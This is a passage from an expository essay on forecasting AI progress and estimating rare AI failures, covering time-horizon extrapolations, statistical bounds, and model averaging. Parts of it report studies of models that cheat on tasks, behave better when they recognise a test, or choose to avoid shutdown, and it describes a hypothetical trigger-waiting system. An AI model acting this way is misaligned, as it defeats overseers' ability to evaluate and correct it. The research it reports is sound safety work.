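The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became widely known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent that year. One of the forecasts behind it extrapolated METR's time horizons, and its two forecasters each gave about 40% probability to a superexponential curve on which every doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $c$, then $n$ doublings take

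$$T\,\frac{1-(1-c)^n}{c}.$$

However large $n$ is, this total never exceeds $T/c$, so the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date. The forecast started from a horizon of 15 minutes (at 80% success) and a first doubling of 4.5 months. One forecaster thought that superhuman coding would require a horizon of ten years, which is about 16 doublings away. Leaving aside the further speed-up that the forecast added for AI's help with research, the dates depend on $c$ as follows:

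| Reduction in each doubling time | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |

A computational physicist who examined the code in 2025 objected that the forecasters had fixed the reduction at 10% with no allowance for error. The starting horizon does not affect the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. When a reader cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's median date for superhuman coding was still 2035. The physicist also fitted two superexponential curves, each with three constants, to METR's data. The curves were almost indistinguishable over the past, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

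The forecasters argued that the step from one-month to two-month tasks needs fewer new skills than the step from one day to two. They also suggested that an AI able to do anything a person can would have an unlimited horizon, though they were unsure that METR's definition allowed one. The critic replied that there are fewer worked examples of long projects to learn from, so the later steps could be harder for AI. Neither side had measurements of the relevant skills. The case for eventual acceleration is plausible, but it gives no reason to choose 10% over another figure.

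Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique before publication. He agreed to drop one argument for the superexponential curve and accepted that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's output. A revised version of the model let the rate of speed-up vary, although he still disagreed with the critique about method. The forecasters had also defended their work by pointing to a second forecast they preferred, but part of that forecast used the same extrapolation.

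The sensitivity persisted in the group's next model. According to a METR note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, a single parameter, which controls how quickly doublings speed up, can move the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would value above all its human software engineers, anywhere between 2028 and 2050. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement about superexponential growth can lead to vastly different predictions, and that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They began to prefer a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers, which doesn't require choosing a threshold in years but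 still requires choosing a curve for the speed-up.

### Evidence from late 2026

By then METR's tasks had become too easy. When a system solves nearly all of them, the results show that its horizon is long but set almost no upper limit on it. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presented METR's results from a new set of tasks, many of them far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best systems could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

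That allows a rough test of the exponentials. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.8 hours in November 2025. Doubling every seven months would give 16 hours a year later, and doubling every 4.3 months would give 33 hours, which is much closer to a working week. Even well-informed forecasters had expected less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. However, the true starting horizon could be up to about four times as long as estimated, and the two measurements use different tasks.

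Some of the new tasks require judgement, and progress on those was less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. A curve fitted to tasks that a program can mark may therefore continue smoothly while progress on other kinds of research work follows a different trend.

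Stronger evidence of acceleration came from inside Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its employees. They concluded that its AI systems were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates:

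| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate (95% interval) | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Systems from all developers | 1.4 |

The choice of method thus matters about as much as statistical error, and so does the choice of systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public systems alone were compatible with a single jump and otherwise unchanged progress, but that adding Anthropic's unreleased systems made this reading untenable. METR guessed that AI's own contribution to research caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

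Future progress depends on whether the acceleration compounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a doubling of overall progress to estimate how much more researchers are getting done. Growth in computing power supplies part of that progress and did not speed up, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast. If research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, its pace grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If better AI keeps multiplying research labour, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But one year of data at 1.9 times the old pace fits a one-off move to a faster steady rate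 about as well as it fits continuing acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence that the acceleration will continue.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

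They reached these dates partly by keeping only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the forecast later. This method relies on the extreme runs of a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong, and its authors could not establish why. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Those dates agree fairly well, but several draw on the same reports from Anthropic, so they do not independently confirm each other.

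The evidence counts strongly against a plateau at the 2025 level and against a return to doubling every seven months. A fast exponential still fits time horizons well, since doubling every 3.6 months is the same tenfold yearly growth that analysts saw at the start of 2026. Anthropic's data favour a curve that bends upwards, at least on well-specified tasks, and make the quadratic and power-law forecasts more credible than they were in early 2026. But the forecast dates for 125-year tasks depend mainly on how sharply the curve bends, and a year of faster progress cannot determine that.

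## Estimating rare failures of AI systems

A 50% time horizon describes tasks that an AI system fails half the time. Safety often depends on much rarer failures, such as a dangerous answer to one request in a million. Developers usually look for these by running many tests and counting the failures. When failures are rare, the count is often zero, which is consistent with a wide range of failure rates.

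### What a clean record rules out

Let $p$ be the chance of failure in each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$, so the largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand trials with no failures give a bound of 0.3%. A bound of one in a million requires three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one.

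Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a deployed language model, because a billion queries would produce about a thousand failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

A record with no failures barely distinguishes between failure rates below the bound, just as a century without a disaster barely distinguishes a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than a thousand separate requests, because the system may treat the rewordings alike.

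### Three curves for success on longer tasks

An alternative is to measure failures where they are common and extrapolate to where they are rare. METR's data allow this, since AI systems fail long tasks often and short ones seldom. The analyst needs a curve for the chance $S(t)$ of completing a task that takes a person time $t$. Three candidates, each with a 50% horizon of $h$, are

$$\text{exponential: } 2^{-t/h}, \qquad \text{Weibull: } 2^{-(t/h)^k}, \qquad \text{log-logistic: } \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

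They differ in the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far:

$$\frac{\ln 2}{h}, \qquad \frac{k\ln 2}{h}\left(\frac{t}{h}\right)^{k-1}, \qquad \frac{\beta}{t}\cdot\frac{(t/h)^{\beta}}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate. The Weibull's hazard rate falls over time if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. The log-logistic's, which METR uses, falls if $\beta$ is 1 or less, and rises and then falls if $\beta$ is larger.

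Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that success rates fall exponentially with task length. If a task is a chain of steps and failing any step ruins the whole, doubling the length squares the chance of success. A system with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The exponential curve fitted METR's data on AI agents about as well as the log-logistic did, and it has one parameter fewer. It fitted the data on people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their rate there was still above 20%.

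In January 2026 an analyst fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data and found that $k$ was below 1 for every AI system. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this as evidence against his assumption of a constant hazard rate. He put $k$ at about 0.6 for most systems and 0.37 for people.

The hazard rate can fall even if a system does not become more reliable as it works. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of failing per hour on half of its tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. In the first hour, 30% of attempts fail. The remaining attempts are mostly at the easier tasks, so only about 24% of them fail in the second hour, although the risk on each task has not changed. Ord raised this possibility in his first paper.

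For a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the curves give the following horizons at higher success rates:

| Curve | 80% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3 h 52 min | 10 min | 1 min |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 1 h 49 min | 37 s | 0.8 s |
| Log-logistic, $\beta = 1.13$ | 3 h 31 min | 12 min | 1.6 min |
| Log-logistic, $\beta = 0.6$ | 1 h 11 min | 20 s | 0.4 s |

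The January analysis did not establish which curve was right. The Weibull fitted better for seven AI systems and the log-logistic for seven others, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic's. If $k$ is 0.6, that ratio corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.13, and the log-logistic's 99.9% horizon is about 120 times the Weibull's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain.

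The factor of twenty does not hold for every system, and the log-logistic can be the more pessimistic of the two. In March 2026 METR examined how much its results depend on the choice of curve. Its estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. These imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6 and a 99% horizon of roughly 20 seconds. METR traced the shallow slope partly to failures on very easy tasks. Under the log-logistic, success on such tasks is nearly certain, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve.

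To measure the effect, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours. Those two figures imply a 99% horizon of four or five minutes instead of 20 seconds. So changing the results on a handful of easy tasks can move the 99% horizon more than tenfold while the 50% horizon changes by a quarter.

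METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. METR then removed one family of related tasks at a time, refitted each curve, and predicted the results on the missing family. A log-logistic with the same slope for every AI system did best. The Weibull, the original log-logistic, and a version that caps success at 99.5% performed about as well as each other.

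Under the capped curve, no task is short enough for a system to succeed 99.9% of the time. Ruling that curve out would take thousands of attempts at easy tasks, since 3,000 trials without a failure only just support a success rate of 99.9%. METR's whole set has about 230 tasks, and repeated attempts at one task are not independent. Held-out data can therefore help choose a curve for the 80% horizon, but not yet for the reliability that a safety-critical system needs.

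### Forecasting from near-failures

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test query by measuring its "elicitation probability", the chance that any single response to it will be harmful, instead of recording only whether one response was harmful. Two queries that both drew a refusal may have chances of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and the difference shows how close the system came to failing.

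The method applies extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest observations. It converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and assumes that the scores have the kind of tail whose maximum follows a Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is then a straight line for high scores. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, the result is a power law:

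$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-\gamma}.$$

Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above $10^{-8}$, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above $10^{-4}$. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 halves the exponent from 8 to 4, so each further tenfold step should halve it again. The forecast is $10^{-2}$ for one query in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for one in 100,000. A developer who tested only a thousand queries would have a warning that wide use will turn up a query that produces the failure one time in ten.

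For the main experiments, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured the probability that several Claude models would give a particular harmful answer or keyword. They then forecast the results for large sets of queries from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared the method with a log-normal curve fitted to all the sampled queries. The errors below are average differences in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of ten:

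| Quantity forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the large set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, which is still large. The forecasts improved with bigger samples. When Jones and colleagues went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten. The Gumbel method also erred more safely, underestimating the highest probability 34% of the time, against 72% for the log-normal. It also worked on misaligned choices, such as whether a model with an ordinary system prompt would choose to avoid being shut down, but these were multiple-choice questions and may not reflect what a model would do in practice.

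The comparison with the log-normal also involves distributions with similar bodies and different tails, and here the researchers could check the answer by running the larger test. They extrapolated by no more than about three orders of magnitude. Going from a thousand queries to a billion spans six, and a line through ten points can be badly wrong at that distance, although the researchers suggest that billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to what they learn. A query that triggers harm every time also goes undetected if the sample contains nothing similar.

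### Estimating failures without finding them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour even when nobody can find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tried to estimate how often a small language model, given inputs from a precisely defined distribution, would choose a particular token as its most likely next one.

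One approach is importance sampling, which searches for the inputs that produce the rare output and corrects for having searched. If $P(x)$ is the normal probability of an input, $R(x)$ its probability in the search, and $F(x)$ is 1 when the input produces the target and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{R(x_i)}.$$

If an input that causes a failure normally turns up once in a billion draws, but once in a thousand during the search, it counts as a millionth of a failure each time the search draws it.

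The other approach works with the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It splits each recorded activation into a part that pushes towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every part of the first kind with every remainder. This turns 10,000 real activations into 100 million artificial ones, some of which may produce the target even if no real one did. The method is valid only if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than this extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

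For probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that the input search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. They propose reaching the rare event in stages. If $s$ measures how close an activation comes to producing the target, and $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ are rising levels that end at the target, then

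$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\prod_{j=2}^{K}\Pr(s \ge L_j \mid s \ge L_{j-1}).$$

Nine stages with a 10% chance each give a combined probability of one in a billion, but each stage needs only enough samples to estimate 10%. At each stage, the program discards the activations that fall short of it, copies the rest, and varies the copies using a fitted model of what activations normally look like. If that model's tail is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

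When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the recombination of activations in models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it in a model with two. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, so someone auditing for catastrophes might reasonably prefer it even though it is less accurate.

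The Alignment Research Center's larger aim is to calculate the probabilities of rare failures from a network's structure. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an action that is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. If a separate feature controls each respect, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the estimate is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling. This estimate assumes that the features activate independently, and if one common cause activates all 20, the probability is 1 in 100.

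ARC recognises this difficulty and gives an example where treating layers separately fails. One layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes the same function and checks whether the two answers match. The answers always match, but an estimator that cannot detect the connection treats them as independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50%.

For simpler networks, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that tracks how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the layers, without running the network on any input. With about the computing power of $N$ ordinary samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ to within 30%. Sampling is nearly useless for probabilities that small. But these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates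 the structure that makes independence fail, and ARC cannot yet account for it.

According to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the method also lacks a description of real inputs, such as the requests people send to a chatbot, and a mathematical definition of the behaviour to avoid. The essay describes the method's principle as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Jones and colleagues have to make that assumption. That is why their method already works on real language models, but also why it would miss a system that behaves differently once the tests are over.

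### Systems that recognise a test

A system that acts safely in every test may have a safe disposition, or it may act safely only when it believes someone is watching. Suppose it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, which it does with probability $q$, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate $u$. The failure rate in tests is then $(1-q)u$, so $n$ clean tests show only that

$$u < \frac{3}{n(1-q)}.$$

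With 3,000 tests without a failure and a $q$ of 99%, $u$ could be as high as 10%. With a $q$ of 99.9%, the tests set no useful limit on $u$. If the system always recognises a test, no number of tests can identify $u$.

Developers now routinely report that their models show awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model, describes significant rates of this awareness, which the model does not always put into words. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. A low rate of such remarks would not be reassuring, because a model can be aware without saying so. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that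 it doubted its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model may appear more cooperative and honest in tests than in deployment, particularly if it infers that its release depends on looking safe. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, peralice calls it tentative, and the comparison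 covers a single environment.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction during a long task. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A model that misreads the purpose of a test can therefore look more dangerous than it is, so a developer cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that every test result is too favourable.

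Observing real use avoids some of this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring provides good evidence about everyday situations, but much weaker evidence about a system that would cause harm only in a rare situation, because it records no harm until that situation arises. ARC gives the example of a system that waits for the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which testers cannot produce in advance. ARC's own method would also miss this system unless the estimate included any information the system had about future inputs.

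## Choosing one model or averaging several

When several models fit the past equally well but disagree about the tail, an analyst who needs a single probability can pick one model or combine them. Picking one requires a reason other than fit. The usual reasons are that the model is simpler, that a known mechanism supports it, that it predicted extreme events in held-out data, or that it is the cautious choice.

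### Reasons for picking one model

In *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk*, Medina and Wei (2026) had to choose among three formulas that fit past losses about equally well. They were designing a catastrophe bond, which pays an insurer out of its investors' money when losses pass an agreed level, and they fitted the formulas to the yearly cost of severe storms in the United States from 1980 to 2024. The Weibull (also called the stretched exponential) had the best AIC score, but the log-normal and the Lomax, a form of power law, were less than two points behind, and a goodness-of-fit test rejected none of the three.

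Simplicity cannot be used to choose between these formulas, since each has two parameters. In other cases, favouring the simpler model can give the wrong tail. *Model selection in extreme value regression* (2026) reports a test on simulated extremes whose location, scale and shape all changed over time. In 93 of 100 data sets, a version of BIC selected a model with a constant shape. The changes in shape affected the simulated records too little to outweigh the penalty for extra parameters.

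A known mechanism is a better reason to choose one model, because it can apply to outcomes outside the record, as plate motion did at Tohoku. But the mechanism may be incomplete. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 American nuclear test. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15 megatons.

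Success on held-out extremes would be the most direct evidence, but it takes a long time to collect. The parameters that Medina and Wei published imply the following chances for a single year:

| Storm losses above | Lomax | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 1 in 32 | 1 in 19 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 170 | 1 in 58 |
| $500 billion | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

The costliest year on record was 2023, at $56 billion. If the log-normal is right and an analyst tracks only how often losses exceed $100 billion, the evidence will take about 400 years on average to favour the log-normal by 20 to 1. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts in general, noting that testing them on rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

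Medina and Wei chose the Lomax partly for mathematical convenience and partly because they considered it more conservative. It is the only one of the three models with a power-law tail, so it must give the highest probabilities for large enough losses. But the log-normal gives a higher probability than the Lomax of exceeding any threshold from about $18 billion to about $100 trillion, which is roughly the yearly output of the world economy. A heavier tail therefore does not guarantee a cautious estimate for losses that could actually occur.

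Medina and Wei also built caution into the decision. They worked out the best level for the bond to start paying under six ways of weighing bad outcomes, all with the same Lomax distribution. The answers ranged from $6 billion to $20 billion, and the highest came from a criterion based only on the worst 5% of outcomes. Caution is better placed in the decision than in the probabilities. If an analyst raises the probabilities and the decision-maker then gives extra weight to bad outcomes, the two of them count the safety margin twice and nobody can tell how large it is. Which model is cautious also depends on the decision, since the Lomax gives the higher chances below $18 billion.

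### Letting the data set the weights

Bayesian model averaging keeps all the models and weights each one by the probability that it is right. For data $y$, models $M_1,\dots,M_K$ and any quantity of interest $\Delta$,

$$p(\Delta \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\Delta \mid M_k, y)\,p(M_k \mid y), \qquad p(M_k \mid y) \propto p(y \mid M_k)\,p(M_k).$$

The last factor, $p(M_k)$, is the weight that the analyst gave the model before seeing the data. If the models have nearly equal likelihoods, the final weights are close to these prior weights. Take again the two models that put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A century without the disaster multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by only 1.09:

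| Prior weight on the 1-in-1,000 model | Weight after a quiet century | Averaged yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1 in 5,500 |
| 50% | 48% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 90% | 89% | 1 in 1,100 |

The prior also enters in a less visible way. When a model has unknown parameters $\theta$, its likelihood is an average over the values they might take:

$$p(y \mid M_k) = \int p(y \mid \theta, M_k)\,p(\theta \mid M_k)\,d\theta.$$

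Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, describe a parameter whose estimate is likely to be between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 100 barely affects the estimate, but it divides the model's weight relative to other models by about ten, because more of the prior covers values that the data rule out. If two models were tied, widening the prior in one of them this way would reduce its weight from 50% to about 9%.

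Bayesian model averaging is optimal if the prior is right and one of the listed models is true. If none of them is true, more data will eventually put all the weight on the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Like AIC and cross-validation, this measure gives the tail almost no weight.

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking instead. It chooses the weights that give the combination, as opposed to each model separately, the best leave-one-out score:

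$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log\bigl(w_1\,p_{1,-t}(y_t) + \dots + w_K\,p_{K,-t}(y_t)\bigr).$$

Here $p_{k,-t}$ is model $k$ fitted without $y_t$, and the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one.

Stacking can keep two flawed models whose errors offset each other, where Bayesian averaging would eventually drop one. But it does not solve the problem of estimating tail risk. If the models agree on the probability of every recorded outcome, all weights give the same score, so the score gives no basis for choosing the weights. If the models differ slightly, chance features of the record can determine the weights.

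Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, notes that a weighted average of models cannot reproduce a true distribution that arises in some other way, such as from adding random quantities together. If the worst floods come from a high tide plus a storm surge, no average of a tide model and a surge model will give the right chance of both at once.

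Where feasible, Yao and colleagues prefer to build one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. The generalised Pareto distribution does this for exponential and power-law tails. The analyst then has to estimate the shape parameter $\xi$, which is difficult but makes the uncertainty explicit.

### Linear and geometric pools

Once the weights are settled, the method of averaging can matter more than the weights do. A geometric pool replaces the linear pool's weighted arithmetic average with a weighted geometric one:

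$$p_{\text{lin}} = \sum_k w_k p_k, \qquad p_{\text{geo}} \propto \prod_k p_k^{\,w_k}.$$

Suppose one model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million and another puts it at 1 in 100:

| Weight on the lower model | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.00025% |

In the second row, the linear pool is $0.9 \times 10^{-6} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2}$ and the geometric pool is $10^{-5.4} \times 10^{-0.2} = 10^{-5.6}$, so the linear pool is about 400 times as large.

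One argument for geometric pools is that an analyst gets the same answer whether they update each forecast on new evidence before pooling or pool first and then update. *Combining Evidence* (2022) explains that a linear pool with fixed weights lacks this property unless one forecast has all the weight. If the analyst also updates the weights, as in Bayesian model averaging, the order doesn't matter for a linear pool either. In favour of linear pools, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a theorem by Dietrich and List that only linear pools both keep any forecast that all the models share and make the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities the models give that event.

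For rival models of a catastrophe, the linear pool is usually the right choice. If exactly one of the two models is right, and the weights are the chances of each being right, the rules of probability give the linear pool. In a geometric pool, a very low probability from one model can pull the result close to zero even if the other model gives a high probability. At Tohoku, the corner magnitude of 7.8 cut the rate of magnitude-9 earthquakes by a factor of more than $10^{27}$, and the corner of 9.3 cut it by less than a third. An equally weighted linear pool keeps more than a third of the original rate. An equally weighted geometric pool divides it by more than $10^{13}$, although half the weight is on a model in which such earthquakes are a real danger. Geometric pooling makes more sense when several forecasters have the same information and each makes a noisy guess at the same probability.

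Far enough out, the tail of a linear pool follows its heaviest component. If $S_k(x)$ is the chance that model $k$ gives to an outcome above $x$, and $h$ is the model with the heaviest tail, then for large $x$

$$S(x) = \sum_k w_k S_k(x) \approx w_h S_h(x),$$

because every other term shrinks to nothing in comparison. Medina and Wei report weights based on AIC of 55% for the Weibull, 24% for the Lomax and 21% for the log-normal. Averaging with these weights gives a chance of about 1 in 8,000 that storm losses exceed $500 billion in a year. The log-normal supplies about nine-tenths of that chance and the Weibull practically none. (The Lomax would take over at the absurdly large losses beyond $100 trillion.) Doubling the weight on the log-normal would roughly double the answer, but leaving it off the list would divide the answer by more than eight, even after sharing out its weight.

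Methods that protect an average from outliers are risky when estimating tail risk. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes a "trimmed" pool, which removes some forecasts before averaging the rest. Trimming might remove the only model that includes a catastrophe. Past data may also show no sign of a heavy-tailed component. *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023) considers an equal mixture of a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one centred on lower values. In a small sample, all the largest observations can come from the normal part, so a curve fitted to them has the wrong tail.

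### Averaging flood models

A study of coastal flooding shows how much depends on what the analyst averages. *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (Wong, Klufas and colleagues, 2017) fitted four versions of a generalised Pareto model to tide-gauge records from Delfzijl in the Netherlands (137 years) and Norfolk, Virginia (89 years). The first version kept all parameters constant. The second let the frequency of storm surges vary with the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that affects winter storms. The third also let the scale of the surges vary, and the fourth also let the shape of the tail vary.

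At Delfzijl, the AIC scores were within three points of each other. Bayesian averaging gave the constant model a weight of 42% and the others 33%, 22% and 4%. The results for Norfolk were similar, and the ranking of the weights became stable only with about 70 years of data. Averaging raised the median estimate of the 100-year surge in 2065 (the level with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year) by 3 centimetres at Delfzijl and 4 at Norfolk.

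Averaging lowered the upper end of the range at Delfzijl, although the paper's title suggests that it raises this end too. The 95th percentile of the estimate fell from 5.10 metres under the constant model to 4.89. Wong and colleagues drew a surge level from each of the four models and averaged the levels, which, as they explain, cancels out extremes. If one model implies 4 metres and another 6, this method gives 5. Averaging the models' probabilities instead, known as a linear pool, keeps both possibilities. It would have put the 95th percentile somewhere between 5.04 and 5.29 metres, the lowest and highest values from the four models. Someone designing a sea wall should therefore average the probabilities rather than the levels.

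### How an unknown spread makes a tail heavy

Averaging can produce a heavy tail even when every model in the average has a thin one. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts from a normal distribution with a known mean $\mu$ and an unknown standard deviation $s$. Each possible $s$ is in effect a separate model. Let the prior be proportional to $s^{-k}$, and let $v$ be the average squared distance of $n$ observations from $\mu$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

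$$p(s \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \propto s^{-(n+k)} \exp\!\left(-\frac{nv}{2s^2}\right).$$

To predict a new value $y$, we average the normal densities over all values of $s$:

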